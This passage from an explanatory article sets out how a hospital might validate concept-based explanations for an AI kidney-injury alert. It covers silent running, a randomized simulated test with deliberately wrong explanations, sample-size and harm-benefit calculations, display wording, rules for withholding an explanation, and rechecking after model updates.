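There seems to be no public record of a deployed patient-monitoring system that explains its alerts to clinicians with concept directions. The nearest case may be the Korean ECG network AiTiALVSD, but Lee, Jang and colleagues used TCAV to describe that network as a whole, not to explain individual results. A hospital that wanted to try such explanations would therefore have no earlier rollout to copy, and should first test them where they can't affect anyone's care.

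In silent running, the software computes the scores on live records but does not show them to the staff treating the patients. This can reveal problems that tests on old records miss. For example, a stored record may date a blood test to when a nurse drew the sample, although the result arrived three hours later. A score that relies on that result could therefore come later on the ward than the old data suggested.

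The analyst should keep every explanation the display would have shown, and ask clinicians to review a random sample of them afterwards. The sample must include patients without the concept. Suppose it contains 60 infected patients and 200 uninfected ones. The display names infection in 54 of the infected patients and dates it to within six hours in 42. It also names infection in 20 of the uninfected patients. The timing test alone gives a success rate of 42 out of 60, or 70%, but only 42 of the 74 explanations on display were right, which is 57%. (The 60 and 200 should reflect the mix of patients who get alerts, since a higher share of uninfected patients would lower the figure further.)

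Silent running also needs to last long enough to catch rare, serious errors, such as naming infection in a patient whose kidneys are failing because of an antibiotic. If no such error occurs in n independent alerts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. The hospital could therefore be fairly sure that the rate is below about 1% after 300 alerts without such an error, but only that it is below about 10% after 30.

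### A simulated test with wrong explanations

The next step is to replay past stays to clinicians hour by hour and ask what they would do. One randomly chosen group sees the alerts alone, and another sees the alerts with explanations. Adding a third group without AI would also show whether the alerts help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) used separate groups like these in radiology, with 24 physicians in the control group and 23 to 30 in each of three groups with different forms of AI advice. Separate groups avoid the problem in the neurosurgeons' experiment, where the explanation always came last.

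The cases should cover every combination of right and wrong:

| | Correct explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| True alarm | Do clinicians choose the right treatment more often? | Do they treat the wrong problem? |
| False alarm | Do they dismiss the alarm more often? | Does the alarm become more convincing? |

The correct explanation of a false alarm identifies what the network responded to, such as a precautionary antibiotic. The wrong explanations should resemble mistakes the system could make. For example, the analyst could replace "drug toxicity" with "infection", or move the onset by a day. The researchers should tell the clinicians beforehand that the study may include errors, but not which cases contain them, and explain everything afterwards. Supervising the sessions would reduce rushing, which may have affected some of the simulated-case research.

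Such a test needs more people than one might expect. Suppose clinicians choose correctly 70% of the time with the alert alone, and the hospital wants to detect a drop to 60% when the explanation is wrong. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, the number of independent answers needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² = 353.

If each clinician judges eight such cases, and the correlation between one clinician's answers is 0.1, the formula for clustered data raises the number of answers needed per group from 353 to 353 × 1.7, or 600, which requires 75 clinicians. A smaller study can still find confusing wording, but it shouldn't be taken as evidence that wrong explanations are harmless.

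The hospital can then combine the two steps. Let q be the share of displayed explanations that are right, G the gain in correct decisions from a right explanation, and L the loss from a wrong one. The average effect is

q·G − (1 − q)·L,

which is positive only if q is greater than L/(G + L). Suppose right explanations add four percentage points and wrong ones cost ten. The explanations must then be right at least 71% of the time to do more good than harm. At the 57% from silent running, they would make decisions about two points worse on average. (These gains and losses are invented, and the formula treats every bad decision as equally serious. If wrong explanations tend to cause worse harm, the bar should be higher.)

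A hospital should set the passing score before the test. If the explanation display fails the test, the hospital can use the alert without it, provided the alert has passed its own validation.

### Wording the display

Suppose a later version passes, with 80% of its explanations right, and the 68-year-old man after bowel surgery is now at hour 60 with a predicted AKI risk of 90%. A display might read:

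> **AKI risk in the next 48 hours: 90%.** The model's activity resembles that of patients treated for suspected infection. This may have started between hours 42 and 54. In testing, 1 in 5 of these notes was wrong. The note is not a diagnosis and does not show what is causing the risk.

"Treated for suspected infection" is clumsier than "infection", but it describes the patients from whom the analyst learned the direction. The range reflects the uncertainty about the start time better than "hour 48" does, and the error rate covers both wrong start times and infections that weren't there. At hour 49 the display couldn't give the same range, because hour 54 would still be in the future. It could instead show "possible start: hour 42 or later".

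Some natural phrases claim too much:

| Avoid | Problem |
|---|---|
| "High risk because of infection" | It sounds as if infection is injuring the kidneys |
| "Infection contributes 25%" | The influence score is a slope, so it is not a share of the risk |
| "No infection detected" | A low score does not rule out infection |
| "Infection resolving" | A falling change score may only mean that the activations have stopped moving |

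Raw presence and influence scores are better left for developers, especially because the influence score shrinks when the predicted risk is high. The FDA's advice to put the most relevant information first and avoid overload also makes sense here. The first line could show the risk and the second the possible concept and its dates, with test results in a details section that opens on request. But the error rate should stay visible, because a busy clinician may never open that section.

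### When to withhold the explanation

The software should withhold the explanation and still send the alert if any of these conditions holds:

- The presence score is within the range that shuffled labels produce.
- Measurements that the concept depends on are missing or old, for example if an infection display has no temperature from the past day.
- Two concepts that call for different treatment, such as infection and drug toxicity, have similar scores.
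- The patient belongs to a group that the tests did not cover, such as children or transplant recipients.
- The network, the concept direction or the hospital's data feed has changed since the last check.

In these cases the display should show "no reliable explanation for this alert", because a clinician might take a blank space to mean that the model had found no infection. The hospital should also count how often the software withholds an explanation. If it withholds 80% of them, the other 20% may not justify the training and attention they require, and clinicians could come to treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the alert is serious.

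These rules have to be in place during silent running and the simulated test. Adding them later would change which patients get an explanation, which would change both q and the test results.

### Checking again after an update

Activations in different copies of a network don't correspond, so retraining makes the old concept direction useless, even if the new network has the same design and similar accuracy. The software should turn off explanations as soon as the new version goes live. The analyst then has to learn a new direction and repeat the statistical and timing checks on patients whose data wasn't used for training. Jennah and colleagues found reversals between copies of one network, which is a good reason not to assume that the old findings still hold.

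The explanation can also become wrong when the network hasn't changed. A new antibiotic policy changes which patients receive the drugs, and a new laboratory machine may shift the measurements. After changes like these, the explanation needs another period of silent running, and clinicians need to mark when each concept was present in a new sample of stays. A small change to the display may need only the simulated test.

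A hospital should check subgroups as well as the overall result. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* (2023) tested explanations from a system that rates surgeons' skill from video. It compared groups of surgeons who operated on prostate glands of different sizes. At one hospital, the explanations were more reliable for one group than for another (0.54 against 0.47 on a precision-recall measure). Reliability did not differ at a second hospital, and the gap was reversed at a third (0.58 against 0.63). Surgical video is very different from hourly records, but patient-monitoring explanations could easily vary in the same way, for instance between surgical patients and patients with long-term kidney disease. If the explanations fall below the passing score for one of these groups, the hospital can withhold them for that group and still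 show them to clinicians treating other patients.
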